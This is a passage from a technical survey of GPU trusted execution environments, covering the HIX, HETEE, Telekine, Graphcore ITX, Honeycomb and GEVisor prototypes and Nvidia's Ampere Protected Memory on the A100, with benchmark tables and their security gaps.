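The prototype used a real GPU, an Nvidia GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. The researchers chose this old gaming card because Gdev, an open-source driver and CUDA platform, did not support newer ones. They ran Gdev inside the GPU enclave, which used SGX, whereas Graviton's prototype had left SGX out. The baseline was unmodified Gdev without protection.

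Their simplest test added or multiplied two square matrices of integers. These are the times in milliseconds:

| Rows and columns | Data copied | Addition, Gdev | Addition, HIX | Multiplication, Gdev | Multiplication, HIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 48 MB | 251 | 259 | 511 | 521 |
| 4,096 | 192 MB | 433 | 729 | 2,580 | 2,880 |
| 8,192 | 768 MB | 1,181 | 2,621 | 18,167 | 19,609 |
| 11,264 | 1,452 MB | 2,081 | 4,881 | 44,919 | 47,770 |

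At the largest matrix size, HIX added 2,800 milliseconds to addition and 2,851 to multiplication. The increases are almost equal because both operations copy two matrices to the GPU and one back. Addition took 2.35 times as long as it did without HIX, but multiplication took only 6.3% longer.

Adding two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*² additions, while multiplying them by the usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Both operations require encrypting 3*n*² numbers, so as *n* grows, encryption becomes a smaller share of the time for multiplication but not for addition. The slowdown for multiplication accordingly fell from 11.6% at 4,096 rows to 7.9% at 8,192 and 6.3% at 11,264.

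In HIX, encryption and the related work added about 1.9 milliseconds per megabyte at the largest size. Graviton's secure copy added about 2.6 milliseconds per megabyte for a 64 MB transfer, but on a different card, with a longer key and a separate hash function.

The researchers also ran nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks:

| Program | Data copied | Gdev (ms) | HIX (ms) | Change |
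|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 256 MB | 246 | 626 | +154% |
| Back Propagation | 160 MB | 325 | 590 | +82% |
| Needleman-Wunsch | 192 MB | 439 | 747 | +70% |
| Breadth-First Search | 50 MB | 209 | 270 | +29% |
| SRAD | 48 MB | 780 | 952 | +22% |
| Gaussian Elimination | 64 MB | 2,466 | 2,420 | −2% |
| LU Decomposition | 32 MB | 272 | 219 | −19% |
| K-nearest Neighbors | 0.5 MB | 179 | 97 | −46% |
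| Hotspot | 12 MB | 212 | 108 | −49% |

The average slowdown was 26.8%, but this figure understates the protection's overhead. Hotspot, LU Decomposition and K-nearest Neighbors ran faster under HIX, which Jang and colleagues attribute to quicker start-up. The other six programs were 59% slower on average. Quicker start-up probably offset some of the encryption overhead in those programs too.

HIX gives each user a separate context on the GPU, with its own address space and key. The GTX 580 could run only one context at a time, so the GPU had to switch between users, and each user's encryption kernels added to the switching. HIX was 45.2% slower than Gdev when both served two users at once, and 39.7% slower when both served four. Jang and colleagues expected newer GPUs, which could run separate contexts simultaneously, to reduce this slowdown.

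The encryption timings come from real kernels running on a physical GPU. The overhead of the hardware checks is less certain, because KVM and QEMU emulated the modified processor's checks in software.

Like Graviton, the HIX prototype lacked on-demand paging, in this case because Gdev did not support it. HIX also does not let GPUs exchange data directly over PCIe, so it suits only a single GPU or several that communicate through the host.

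### The driver joins the TCB

Graviton lets the driver remain untrusted, but HIX has to trust the parts of it that control the GPU. These parts write the page tables for every user's context, so a bug in them could expose one user's data to another.

GPU drivers are large. Wang and colleagues count about 300,000 lines of code in Gdev and 1.4 million in Nvidia's official kernel driver. Wu (2023) also objects to driver size in an earlier design, which moved the driver out of the operating system's kernel and guarded it with a hypervisor. Wu adds that outsiders may be unable to move the driver this way because most commercial GPU drivers are proprietary.

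HIX would therefore need Nvidia's help even though it does not change Nvidia's hardware. It would also need Intel to change the instruction set, the page table walker and the root complex. Jang and colleagues call the hardware changes minor, but Wang and Oswald describe them as non-trivial.

### Physical attacks

HIX, like Graviton, leaves data in GPU memory unencrypted. This is riskier under HIX because it is meant for ordinary cards, many of which have separate memory chips.

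The PCIe bus is another weakness. A tap on the bus would reveal the commands, though not the encrypted matrices. An attacker with special hardware could also inject packets that read GPU memory or issue commands. The four checks would not stop these packets, because they never pass through the CPU's address translation. The lockdown would not stop them either, because it only keeps packets from the host on the right route.

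In *Common Counters*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied GPU memory encryption, which requires changes to the GPU. One of them, Jaehyuk Huh, had also worked on HIX.

### Trusting a GPU that cannot sign

Graviton's GPU proves its identity with a key that its manufacturer built in. The GTX 580 used with HIX has no such key, so a remote user must rely on evidence from the CPU. SGX attestation shows that a genuine Intel processor is running the GPU enclave and that the enclave contains the GPU vendor's driver code. The measurement also covers the PCIe route. The root complex recognises only real devices, so an attacker can't register a GPU emulated in software.

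The GPU enclave then reads the GPU's BIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card, and verifies that it is genuine. It also resets the GPU to remove any malicious code that was running before the enclave took control.

These steps show that the driver is communicating with a physical device in a particular slot, but they do not show who made the device. The key exchange does not settle this either. In the standard three-party form of Diffie–Hellman, the user enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU choose secret numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and all three compute

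*K* = *g*<sup>*abc*</sup> mod *p*,

where *g* and *p* are public. Any device can choose a *c* and complete the exchange. A counterfeit card that returned a copy of the right BIOS would pass the BIOS check and receive the user's data.

Jang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the card is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. Wang and colleagues credit HIX with a hardware root of trust on the GPU, but Jang and colleagues describe no key or signature there. The assumption is reasonable against a hacker who has taken over the operating system remotely, but much weaker if the user distrusts the cloud company, whose staff can replace the card.

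Even with a genuine card, the BIOS check covers only part of the firmware. Zhu and colleagues found that Nvidia GPUs contain small auxiliary processors for jobs such as power management, and that the driver loads their code each time it initialises the GPU. They replaced the code on one of these processors with a version that did its normal job but also read and wrote the host's memory. Under HIX, the trusted driver would load a clean copy after the reset. Earlier code could still survive if the reset was not thorough, and Nvidia had published little about these processors.

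*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later demonstrated the danger on Arm's Mali GPUs by attacking TEEs that protected the GPU from the CPU side but left its embedded microcontroller outside the TCB. The GPU did not cryptographically verify the microcontroller's firmware at start-up, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could load a malicious version. According to *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), the attack could extract data at more than 40 MB/s. HIX is less exposed than those designs because the operating system cannot reach the GPU once the enclave owns it, but the GPU still cannot prove to HIX which firmware it is running.

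Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tried to get such proof from a GPU without a built-in key. In *SAGE*, they had an Nvidia A100 compute a checksum of the code it was running while an SGX enclave timed it. Tampering should either change the checksum or delay it noticeably. This tests the running code more directly than HIX's BIOS check does, but the enclave must know the GPU's exact model and clock speed, because a faster device could use the spare time to forge the checksum.

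## Other prototypes, 2019 to 2023

Unlike Graviton and HIX, HETEE (Heterogeneous TEE) changes neither the GPU nor the CPU. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Indiana University posted it in April 2019, the same month HIX appeared.

### HETEE: a trusted controller in the rack

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes a tamper-resistant box that holds ordinary GPUs and a small separate computer, the security controller. The GPUs, the controller and the host all connect to a PCIe switch, a chip that routes packets among several computers and devices. Only the controller can set the switch's routing tables. It assigns the GPUs to the host for ordinary use, but for a confidential job it assigns them to itself, which removes them from the host's address space.

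The controller runs its own version of Linux with the GPU driver and CUDA. The host only stores and forwards encrypted messages:

1. The user checks an attestation report from the controller and agrees on a key with it. The controller signs the report with a key that the manufacturer burned into its chip.
2. The host asks the controller for a task queue and a number of GPUs.
3. The user sends the program, encrypted and signed, through the queue. The controller decrypts it and runs it.
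4. The data follows in the same way. The program passes it to the GPUs and collects the results, which the controller encrypts and writes to the host's memory.

The GPUs have no keys of their own, and the report covers only the controller's software. Trust in a GPU therefore depends on the box and on how well the controller cleans the GPU before each confidential job. On an Nvidia Titan X, overwriting the 12 GB of main memory took 44 milliseconds, and overwriting the threads' local memory took 50. The registers, shared memory and caches each took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Cutting the power was the most thorough method but took minutes. Zhu, Hou and colleagues recommended combining overwriting with Nvidia's reset functions, which clears most of the storage they knew about. They acknowledged that they would need the manufacturer's help to clean a GPU completely.

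HETEE also relies on the assumption that malicious code on a GPU cannot block a reset. The 2017 attack by Zhu, Kim and colleagues, which replaced the code on one of an Nvidia GPU's auxiliary processors, casts some doubt on that assumption because HETEE regularly gives the untrusted host full use of the GPUs.

Data travels unencrypted between the controller and the GPUs, so the design relies on the box to keep out anyone with a PCIe probe. The researchers suggested a wire mesh to detect drilling, and circuits that self-destruct when someone opens the case. *T-Edge* (2024) objects that HETEE is closed-source, which makes its security harder to evaluate.

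The first prototype could measure delays but provided no protection. It had four Tesla M40 GPUs and a controller built on a programmable chip with a 600 MHz ARM processor. The researchers found no Nvidia driver for that processor, so the controller decrypted each task and sent it back to the untrusted host, which ran the driver, CUDA and the machine learning software. The prototype also used a simpler PCIe switch instead of the reconfigurable one.

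Across six image-recognition networks, throughput on one GPU fell by an average of 12.34% for inference (running a trained network) and 9.87% for training. The time to process a single inference task rose by 121.4%. The detour through the host accounted for 14.6% of the total time, so a real HETEE would be somewhat faster. The average also hides large differences between networks. These are inference throughputs, relative to one unprotected GPU:

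| Network and batch size | 1 GPU, unprotected / HETEE | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 16 images | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.24 / 0.62 | 1.57 / 0.61 |
| GoogLeNet, 16 images | 1.00 / 0.74 | 1.35 / 0.82 | 1.61 / 0.80 |
| VGG16, 64 images | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.94 / 1.78 | 3.34 / 3.04 |
| ResNet152, 64 images | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.81 / 1.73 | 3.17 / 2.97 |

AlexNet has only eight layers and finishes a small batch so quickly that the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so adding more GPUs does not speed it up. ResNet152 has 152 layers, and the longer route barely slows it.

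*Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that serves a whole rack of servers. It moves the GPU driver and the machine learning software from the controller to small servers that run the enclaves, which simplifies the controller's software. The researchers reported that ResNet152 lost at most 2.17% of its throughput in inference and 0.95% in training. Much of the apparent improvement over 12.34% comes from the choice of network, since ResNet152 had lost only 1 to 7% of its inference throughput on one GPU in 2019.

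The extra hardware costs much less than the GPUs. For eight GPUs, the 2019 paper estimated the cost of the controller, two switch chips and their circuit boards at $2,779, excluding the tamper-resistant box. At the prices it used, that is about 4% of the cost of eight Tesla V100s, or 17% of the cost of eight cheaper Tesla P4s.

Another advantage of HETEE is that the host can observe only how long a job takes and how often encrypted data arrives, because the driver and its commands stay inside the box.

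### Telekine: what the timing of commands reveals

Under Graviton or HIX, the host cannot read a program's data, but it can see when the GPU starts and finishes each piece of work. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) used that timing to work out what an encrypted image showed.

Hunt and colleagues targeted ResNet50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each layer runs as roughly one kernel, and the GPU notifies the host when a kernel finishes. A layer's running time depends slightly on which features the image contains. They suspected that multiplication by zero was the cause, since it may take the GPU a different amount of time than other multiplications. An attacker can run their own images through the network, record how long each kernel takes, and train a second model to guess an image's class from those times.

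When the image came from one of two known classes, the attack picked the right one 78% of the time. Accuracy was 55% with three classes and 42% with four, where guessing would give 33% and 25%. With 30 classes, the attack was more than 1.9 times as accurate as guessing. Predictions based only on the total running time were little better than guessing.

The attack still worked when images were processed in batches. With batches of 32 images and four possible classes, it identified the main class 65.4% of the time when every image belonged to that class, and 56.1% of the time when nine in ten did.

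The attacker needs a short list of candidate images, and the attack does not reconstruct the image itself. The published figures come from AMD GPUs, and in preliminary tests this particular attack was much weaker on Nvidia's.

Telekine runs the application and the GPU runtime on the user's computer, which sends encrypted commands over the internet to a GPU in the cloud. An untrusted program on the cloud machine, the relay, passes them to the GPU. The commands leave on a fixed timetable. In the machine learning tests, the user's computer sent 512 kernel launches of 320 bytes each every 15 milliseconds, and 1 MB of data went in each direction every 30 milliseconds. When the application has less to send, Telekine adds launches that do nothing and transfers of dummy data. Hunt and colleagues call this a data-oblivious stream because its timing and message sizes do not depend on the data.

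A program's commands have to run in order, so a GPU normally delays a copy until earlier kernels in the same queue have finished. The time of the copy therefore reveals how long those kernels took. Telekine uses separate queues for kernels and copies and synchronizes them on the GPU.

Suppose a program sends a matrix, multiplies it and fetches the product. Telekine first launches a small kernel that loops until the matrix appears in a staging buffer with an expected tag. The multiplication waits behind this kernel in the queue. Another small kernel then writes the product to a second buffer and adds a new tag. The user's computer fetches the second buffer at every scheduled time, whether or not the product is ready. It discards the contents until the tag matches. The host therefore observes the same traffic however long the multiplication takes.

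Telekine requires more of the GPU than Graviton provides. The GPU must prevent leaks between users, most simply by serving one at a time. It must not send an interrupt when a kernel ends, and it must take commands from the queue at a steady rate. It must also turn off its performance counters, as Nvidia later did on the H100.

Hunt and colleagues had no GPU with a TEE. They used AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 cards, whose software was open enough to modify, and imitated the delay of decrypting launch commands by having the relay do it. The baseline was an unprotected machine with its own GPU. Over a simulated connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, training slowed as follows:

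| Network | Sending commands over the network | With encryption | With the fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| InceptionV3 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| DenseNet | 13% | 16% | 22% |

The timetable adds only 3 to 6 percentage points. Distance has a larger effect, and with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, training DenseNet took 2.09 times as long as the baseline.

Telekine is slow for inference on single images. ResNet50 took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, or 13.7 times as long, because a short computation still has to wait for the timetable. With 256 images at a time, the slowdown was 21%. The host can still see a job's total running time unless the user disguises it, and the choice of timetable can reveal what kind of program is running.

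**Designs that exclude side channels.** Graviton and HIX exclude side channels from their threat models. This timing attack needs neither physical access nor a flaw in the TEE. The hostile operating system, which both designs are meant to resist, only has to record when GPU kernels finish. Where the attack works, the host learns something about what a medical scan shows, even though the scan's pixels are encrypted. The exclusion therefore limits how far either design can promise to keep input data secret.

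Adding a CPU enclave does not stop the leak, which is in the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Hunt and colleagues avoided CPU TEEs because Intel's and Arm's did not protect against side channels either.

### Graphcore's TEE in a manufactured chip

Vaswani and Volos, two of Graviton's designers, found a different way to do without a CPU TEE. With colleagues at Microsoft and Graphcore, they put experimental TEE hardware into a real processor, Graphcore's GC200. Graphcore's processors, which it calls Intelligence Processing Units (IPUs), compete with GPUs in machine learning. The team named the hardware IPU Trusted Extensions, or ITX, in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022).

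The IPU is easier to protect than a GPU. Its 1,472 cores each have their own memory on the chip, about 900 MB in total, so no memory bus leaves the package. The compiled program already specifies what each core does and when data moves, whereas a GPU depends on the host's driver and runtime to direct it as it runs. Each confidential job takes over the whole IPU, so no other user can observe the job from the same chip.

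**Attestation.** The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). When it first starts, the CCU generates a random secret that never leaves it, so even the manufacturer does not know it. It derives three key pairs from this secret:

| Key pair | Derived from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | The secret | Identifies the board permanently |
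| Platform identity key | The secret and a hash of the second bootloader | Identifies the board with that bootloader |
| Attestation key | The secret and hashes of the second bootloader and the main firmware | Signs attestation reports |

Each key signs a certificate for the one below it, and Graphcore would certify the top two. If someone changes the firmware, the attestation key changes too, and the altered firmware cannot sign as the original. However, the second bootloader can use the card identity key, so a malicious version with Graphcore's signature could falsely attest that other firmware was running. Vaswani and colleagues describe a fix but did not build it.

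A hospital might want to train another company's model on its records using an untrusted server. The company compiles and encrypts the model on a computer it trusts, the hospital encrypts its records, and both upload the encrypted files to the server.

The CCU then switches the IPU into trusted mode, in which the host cannot reach the cores' memory or the configuration registers. The CCU wipes the memory and signs a report that covers the registers, the job's description and the identities of the parties. The hospital and the company each check the report and send the CCU their decryption keys, encrypted so that only the CCU can read them. Both can then go offline. The IPU returns the trained model encrypted and leaves trusted mode only through a reset that wipes its memory again.

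Graviton needed a CPU enclave to hold the keys and direct the GPU. In ITX the CCU holds the keys and the compiled program directs the work, so nothing on the host needs protection.

**The encrypted data path.** Graviton decrypts data in software, while ITX has four hardware AES-GCM engines between the cores and the PCIe connection, two for each direction. Each engine handles 16 GB/s, so together they can process data as fast as the bus carries it.

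Data travels in frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame begins with a 16-byte initialisation vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key, and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag. Together they take up 32 bytes, or 3.1% of a full frame. The compiler builds each IV from the data stream's identifier and the frame's position in the stream. When a frame arrives, the engine checks the tag and decrypts the contents. The core then compares the IV with the expected value, so a host that repeats or reorders frames triggers a security exception.

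The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave the cores and their memory unchanged. This result from real silicon gives some support to Graviton's claim that such changes are simple, although this chip's design is unusually well suited to them.

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX by training three sizes of ResNet on Cifar-10, the image set used to test Graviton. They used a development board running at a reduced 900 MHz. The largest network, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds to train with ITX and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. For the smallest, ResNet-20, the overhead was 58%.

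The overhead of "less than 5%" reported in the paper's abstract holds for the largest network but not the smallest. Nearly all the overhead came from loading keys and settings into the encryption engines, and only 1.3% of it came from encrypted transfers. The researchers attributed this to unoptimised firmware and expected the start-up overhead to be negligible for models that train for days or weeks. That is plausible, but they did not test such a model.

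With ITX on, the IPU trained 13 to 17 times as fast as a CVM with 48 AMD processor cores. For a customer who needed a TEE and whose only alternative was CPUs, the speedup from the IPU would have far outweighed the slowdown from encryption.

The prototype used only one of the board's two IPUs and did not encrypt the links between them. An attacker with physical access could tap the connection from the CCU to the IPU and steal the keys. The program that loads the job did not yet compare its hash with the job's description. Vaswani and colleagues say that later IPUs could guard against physical attacks by putting the root of trust on the chip and encrypting the links between IPUs. They left attempts to break the design to future work.

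**Dates and availability.** The paper dates from May 2022, but the chip is older. Graphcore's *Introducing second generation IPU systems for AI at scale* announced the GC200 as part of a computer called the M2000. VentureBeat's *Graphcore's M2000 AI computer can achieve a petaflop of processing power* (2020) covered the launch on 15 July 2020. In November, Synopsys (2020), which supplied the design software, said the design had gone to the factory on schedule. If the development board carried the same silicon as the product, the TEE circuits were finished by mid-2020, less than two years after Graviton. That would suggest that adding the circuits was not the slowest part of making a product.

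ITX probably never became available to customers. The researchers ran it on a board that was not for sale, and they describe certificates that Graphcore "would" issue if it put the feature into production, for which "significant work remains". Microsoft, which had invested in Graphcore and offered an earlier IPU on its Azure cloud, had an obvious use for the feature. But by the time Vaswani and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2023, three of the four Graphcore engineers among them had left for other companies.

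### Honeycomb and GEVisor: protection for existing GPUs

In 2023, two groups returned to protecting GPUs that people already owned. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued that the hardware changes in many GPU TEE designs have a "long lead time" before deployment, and that new software checks might counter new attacks much faster than new hardware could. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim (2023) similarly argued that a flaw in a hardware TEE is likely to remain until the manufacturer releases another GPU. Their claim is fair for flaws in the circuits but too strong for flaws in firmware, which a manufacturer can update.

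**Honeycomb** checks a kernel before the GPU runs it. If the check shows that the kernel can access only permitted memory, users who distrust each other can share the GPU.

The check works because GPU kernels tend to use memory in regular patterns. Suppose a kernel fills an array with zeros, using 100 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes one four-byte number at the address

*address* = *base* + 4 × (256 × *block* + *thread*),

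where *block* runs from 0 to 99 and *thread* from 0 to 255. The largest value in the brackets is 25,599, so the kernel writes only to the 102,400 bytes that start at *base*. Honeycomb's validator works out such formulas from the kernel's machine code, so it need not trust the compiler. It then compares the range with the memory that the kernel may use. Where it cannot prove an access safe, the developer has to add a check that runs with the kernel. ResNet18 and the language model BERT needed no such checks for inference.

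Safe kernels don't protect an application if the driver can still change the GPU's page tables, so Honeycomb runs the driver in a separate virtual machine above a small monitor. The monitor stops the driver from mapping one application's private page into another's memory, much as Graviton's command processor does in hardware. A second monitor inside each application's CVM encrypts data bound for the GPU and ensures that the application launches only kernels that have passed the check.

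Checking every kernel also speeds up communication between enclaves. Under Graviton, two users who want to exchange data have to encrypt it and send it through the host's memory. Honeycomb can copy it unencrypted within the GPU's memory, because its checks ensure that no other kernel can read or alter it on the way. The direct copy was up to 529 times as fast.

Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on an AMD RX 6900 XT with 23 applications. BERT and NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, slowed down by about 2%. Honeycomb's trusted computing base (TCB) was 18 times smaller than that of a comparable Linux system.

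Honeycomb avoids new GPU hardware but still needs a trusted path for MMIO between the CPU and the GPU. The prototype used SEV-TIO, AMD's extension of its CVMs to devices. As an alternative, the researchers suggest a hypervisor that guards the path, in a server that detects tampering. They also trust the GPU's memory, reasoning that modern GPUs usually carry it inside the package. That reasoning does not apply to the card they tested, the RX 6900 XT, a gaming card with separate GDDR6 chips.

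**GEVisor** needs only an Intel processor with SGX and an ordinary Nvidia GPU. The application and the GPU runtime run in an SGX enclave, and the driver stays in the untrusted operating system. SGX cannot protect traffic between the enclave and a device, so Wu and colleagues added a small hypervisor beneath the operating system.

The hypervisor controls a second layer of address translation, which the operating system cannot change, and uses it to reserve the DMA and MMIO buffers for the enclave that is using the GPU. HIX put similar checks into the processor's page table walker, so it needed a new CPU. GEVisor also isolates the enclave's GPU context from others. For attestation, it combines SGX's report on the enclave with a report on the hypervisor from the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers.

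The hypervisor has about 3,800 lines of code, few enough for Wu and colleagues to verify its security properties formally. They used one tool to check the design and another to check the code. Neither Graviton nor HIX had such a proof.

On a GPU from Nvidia's Pascal generation, GEVisor slowed deep learning by an average of 13.1% and the Rodinia benchmarks by 18%. HIX's average slowdown on Rodinia was higher, but its test used a much older card. GEVisor gains speed by leaving the data unencrypted on its way to the GPU and relying on the hypervisor to keep other software away from it. Anyone who taps the PCIe bus can therefore read the data, though Wu and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat model. Their proof covers only the hypervisor, and the design still trusts the GPU's firmware and the firmware that starts and manages the host.

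## Nvidia's partial version on the A100, 2020 to 2022

While researchers were emulating new hardware or finding ways to do without it, Nvidia tried to build a TEE from parts that its GPUs already had. The result, Ampere Protected Memory (APM), ran on the A100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2020, and took its central mechanism from copy protection for films.

### A memory region built for films

According to Microsoft's *GPU-Based Content Protection with D3D11 Video*, a protected film reaches the GPU's decoder compressed and encrypted, and the decoder receives a key to decrypt it. The decoded frames then have to be stored unencrypted in GPU memory, where other software might copy them.

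Nvidia stores these frames in an area of GPU memory called a video protected region (VPR). Any engine that reads from the region triggers a fault if it tries to write outside it. The only exception is a secured display engine, which can send the frames to a screen. Other engines can still process the frames, for example to resize them, if they write the result to the region.

Copy protection and confidential computing have a similar opponent, the person who controls the machine. When confidential computing emerged, a few Nvidia engineers asked whether the VPR, or something like it, could guard computation. They realised that the A100's generation of GPUs, called Ampere, had the building blocks for a partial version. New firmware could create an enclave in GPU memory that followed the same rule but had a different exit:

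| | Video protected region | Ampere Protected Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Decoded film frames | A user's unencrypted data |
| Engine that can take contents out | Display engine | SEC2, a security microcontroller |
| Destination | A screen, over HDMI or DisplayPort | Memory outside the region, in encrypted form |
| Other engines that read the contents | Fault if they write outside | Fault if they write outside |

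Nvidia's interest in protecting graphics memory goes back further. *Method and system for protecting content in graphics memory* (Wyatt, 2016), an Nvidia-owned patent from a 2007 application, describes a map of privilege levels for pages of memory. In one version, the map sits in a region that the CPU and the GPU's rendering and video engines cannot reach. Graviton later kept its page-ownership table in a similar hidden region. The patent's mechanism differs from the VPR's rule about writing, so APM is at most a related design.

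### How Ampere Protected Memory works

Microsoft's researchers described the process in *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* (2022). Suppose a program wants to multiply matrices *A* and *B* to give *C*, and the GPU driver runs in a TEE on the CPU:

1. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and marks part of its HBM as protected. It blocks MMIO access to this part from the host and from other GPUs.
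2. The driver requests an attestation report. SEC2 signs the report, which includes measurements of the firmware on the GPU and its microcontrollers. The driver checks that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia product running known good firmware.
3. The driver and SEC2 agree on a session key by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which a host authenticates a device and agrees keys with it.
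4. The driver encrypts *A* and *B* and writes them to a bounce buffer, which is host memory outside the CPU's TEE.
5. SEC2 decrypts the matrices and copies them into the protected region.
6. The GPU's cores multiply the unencrypted matrices and leave *C* in the region.
7. SEC2 encrypts *C* and writes it outside the region, and the driver decrypts it in the TEE.

The attestation keys follow the same pattern as Graviton's. The attestation report lets the driver reject a GPU with old or malicious firmware, or one that the host has not put into confidential mode. HIX, which used an unmodified GPU, had no comparable defence.

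SEC2 did more of the work on the A100 than on the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the H100's SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The H100's copy engines have their own encryption hardware. The A100 already had a SEC2, although Gu and colleagues describe it as a microcontroller designed specifically for confidential computing on GPUs.

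On the A100, all protected data had to pass through this one microcontroller in both directions, which probably made transfers slow. The multiplication should have run at close to normal speed, since the cores worked on unencrypted data in HBM.

### What it left exposed

According to Nvidia, APM could keep data confidential but not code, and it did not protect the integrity of either. An attacker could therefore see the program and make it give wrong answers. Nvidia named the feature Ampere Protected Memory to avoid confusion with full confidential computing.

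Because of the rule about writing, data could stay secret even when code was unprotected. If a hostile host replaces the multiplication kernel with its own, the new kernel can read *A*, but trying to copy *A* to ordinary memory causes a fault. SEC2 can take *A* out of the region only after encrypting it with a key that the host does not have.

In principle, information could still escape through a kernel's running time, which the rule about writing does not restrict. A malicious kernel could run for longer when a particular bit of *A* is 1, and the host could time it. Hunt and colleagues had recovered information from accidental differences in kernels' running times, and a kernel written to leak data should reveal more.

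The rule also does not ensure that *C* is correct. The attacker's kernel can write a false product inside the region without causing a fault, and SEC2 then encrypts it like any other result. Zhu, Kim and colleagues had shown an attack of this kind in 2017. A film needs much less protection against tampering, because someone who wants to copy it gains nothing by corrupting the picture.

Microsoft's description of APM is compatible with Nvidia's. It specifies that only "authenticated and encrypted traffic" can enter or leave the protected region. Authentication normally reveals tampering, but a check on data as it crosses the bus cannot detect what a substituted kernel does to the data afterwards. Microsoft also credited APM only with data confidentiality, and expected the H100's generation, Hopper, to add integrity.

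These gaps mattered more to some customers than to others. APM could keep a neural network's weights secret because they are data, but the kernels that process them are code and could reveal much of the network's structure. A company that wanted to hide its model's design would have needed more than APM, as would a hospital that had to rely on a model's answers.

### Why new firmware could go no further

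Nvidia could build APM on the finished A100 by changing only its firmware. The chip's circuits could already enforce the film rule, and SEC2 could run new code to exchange keys, sign reports and encrypt data.

Protecting code would have required encrypting and authenticating every command and kernel on its way to the GPU. SEC2 was the only engine that could take data out of the enclave and encrypt it, and firmware could not add encryption circuits to the copy engines. Sending every command through SEC2 might have worked, but a microcontroller would then have had to handle every kernel launch. In Graviton's tests, authenticating commands in software caused several times as much slowdown as using a modelled hardware engine.

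The host needs some of the GPU's control registers to manage the GPU, but it could use others to interfere with a running program. Nvidia did not add a hardware filter to separate the two groups until the H100, so a hostile host presumably kept access to registers on the A100 that could affect a computation.

The A100's ability to report on its own state was also limited. Microsoft described the A100 as having a hardware root of trust and a start-up process that measured the firmware (measured boot), but Nvidia lists an on-chip root of trust and measured boot as new in Hopper. Nvidia says earlier generations had encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and defences against fault injection. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint talk by Nvidia and Microsoft, classed the A100's attestation as "partial". The A100 could probably prove its identity and report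 some of its firmware, but not its full state.

Nvidia built APM as a proof of concept. It turned to the H100 for the missing features, though that chip was already late in its hardware development.

### Microsoft's part and the link to Graviton

Nvidia's engineers trace the mechanism to film protection. In their post, Microsoft's researchers credited their own group with the goal, writing that it had proposed confidential GPUs in two papers, Graviton and an earlier one on machine learning with trusted processors. Vaswani and Volos, who had both worked on Graviton, wrote the post with Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa.

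The collaboration began in 2020. Fournet (2024), in *Confidential Computing*, dated it "2020—2024", and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing*, wrote in March 2023 that the companies had worked together for three years. But Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, wrote in March 2022 in *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* (2022) that the companies had spent the past year bringing A100s with APM to Azure. The research may have started in 2020 and the work on Azure about a year later.

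These accounts do not show that Nvidia took APM's design from Graviton. The attestation keys are similar, but the memory protection works differently. Graviton's command processor checks who owns a page before mapping it, whereas APM restricts where an engine can write after it has read protected data. Graviton also encrypts commands, which would have addressed APM's main weakness. Graviton probably influenced the A100's goal more than its mechanism.

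Microsoft's researchers listed five things that a confidential GPU needed:

- a mode that isolates all sensitive state from the host
- an on-chip root of trust that can attest to that state
- a driver that checks the attestation and encrypts all communication with the GPU
- hardware encryption for traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between them
- support in the hypervisor and guest operating system for attaching a GPU to a CPU TEE.

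They also wanted to avoid significant changes to the GPU's internal design, which made the reuse of an existing mechanism attractive.

APM met the first three requirements only in part. It could not meet the fourth, because only the SEC2 microcontroller could move protected data out of a GPU. A training job spread across several A100s would have had to send every exchange of protected data through these microcontrollers.

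### The Azure preview

Microsoft announced a private preview on 22 March 2022, the same month that Nvidia announced the H100. In his post, Russinovich invited customers to sign up, but the researchers' post that day described the preview as already under way. Neither post gives the date the first customer gained access. Each virtual machine could have up to four A100s, each with 80 GB of HBM.

The preview did not meet the fifth requirement. The researchers had described a driver running inside a CPU TEE, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show that the preview used a Trusted Launch virtual machine. Trusted Launch uses secure boot and a virtual security chip to check the software that a virtual machine starts with, but it does not hide the machine's memory from the hypervisor. A hostile hypervisor could therefore have read the matrices before the driver encrypted them, or stolen the session key.

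The data was encrypted on the PCIe bus and isolated inside the GPU, but the cloud operator could in principle read it on the CPU. For a customer who distrusted Azure, this was a more serious gap than APM's lack of integrity protection.

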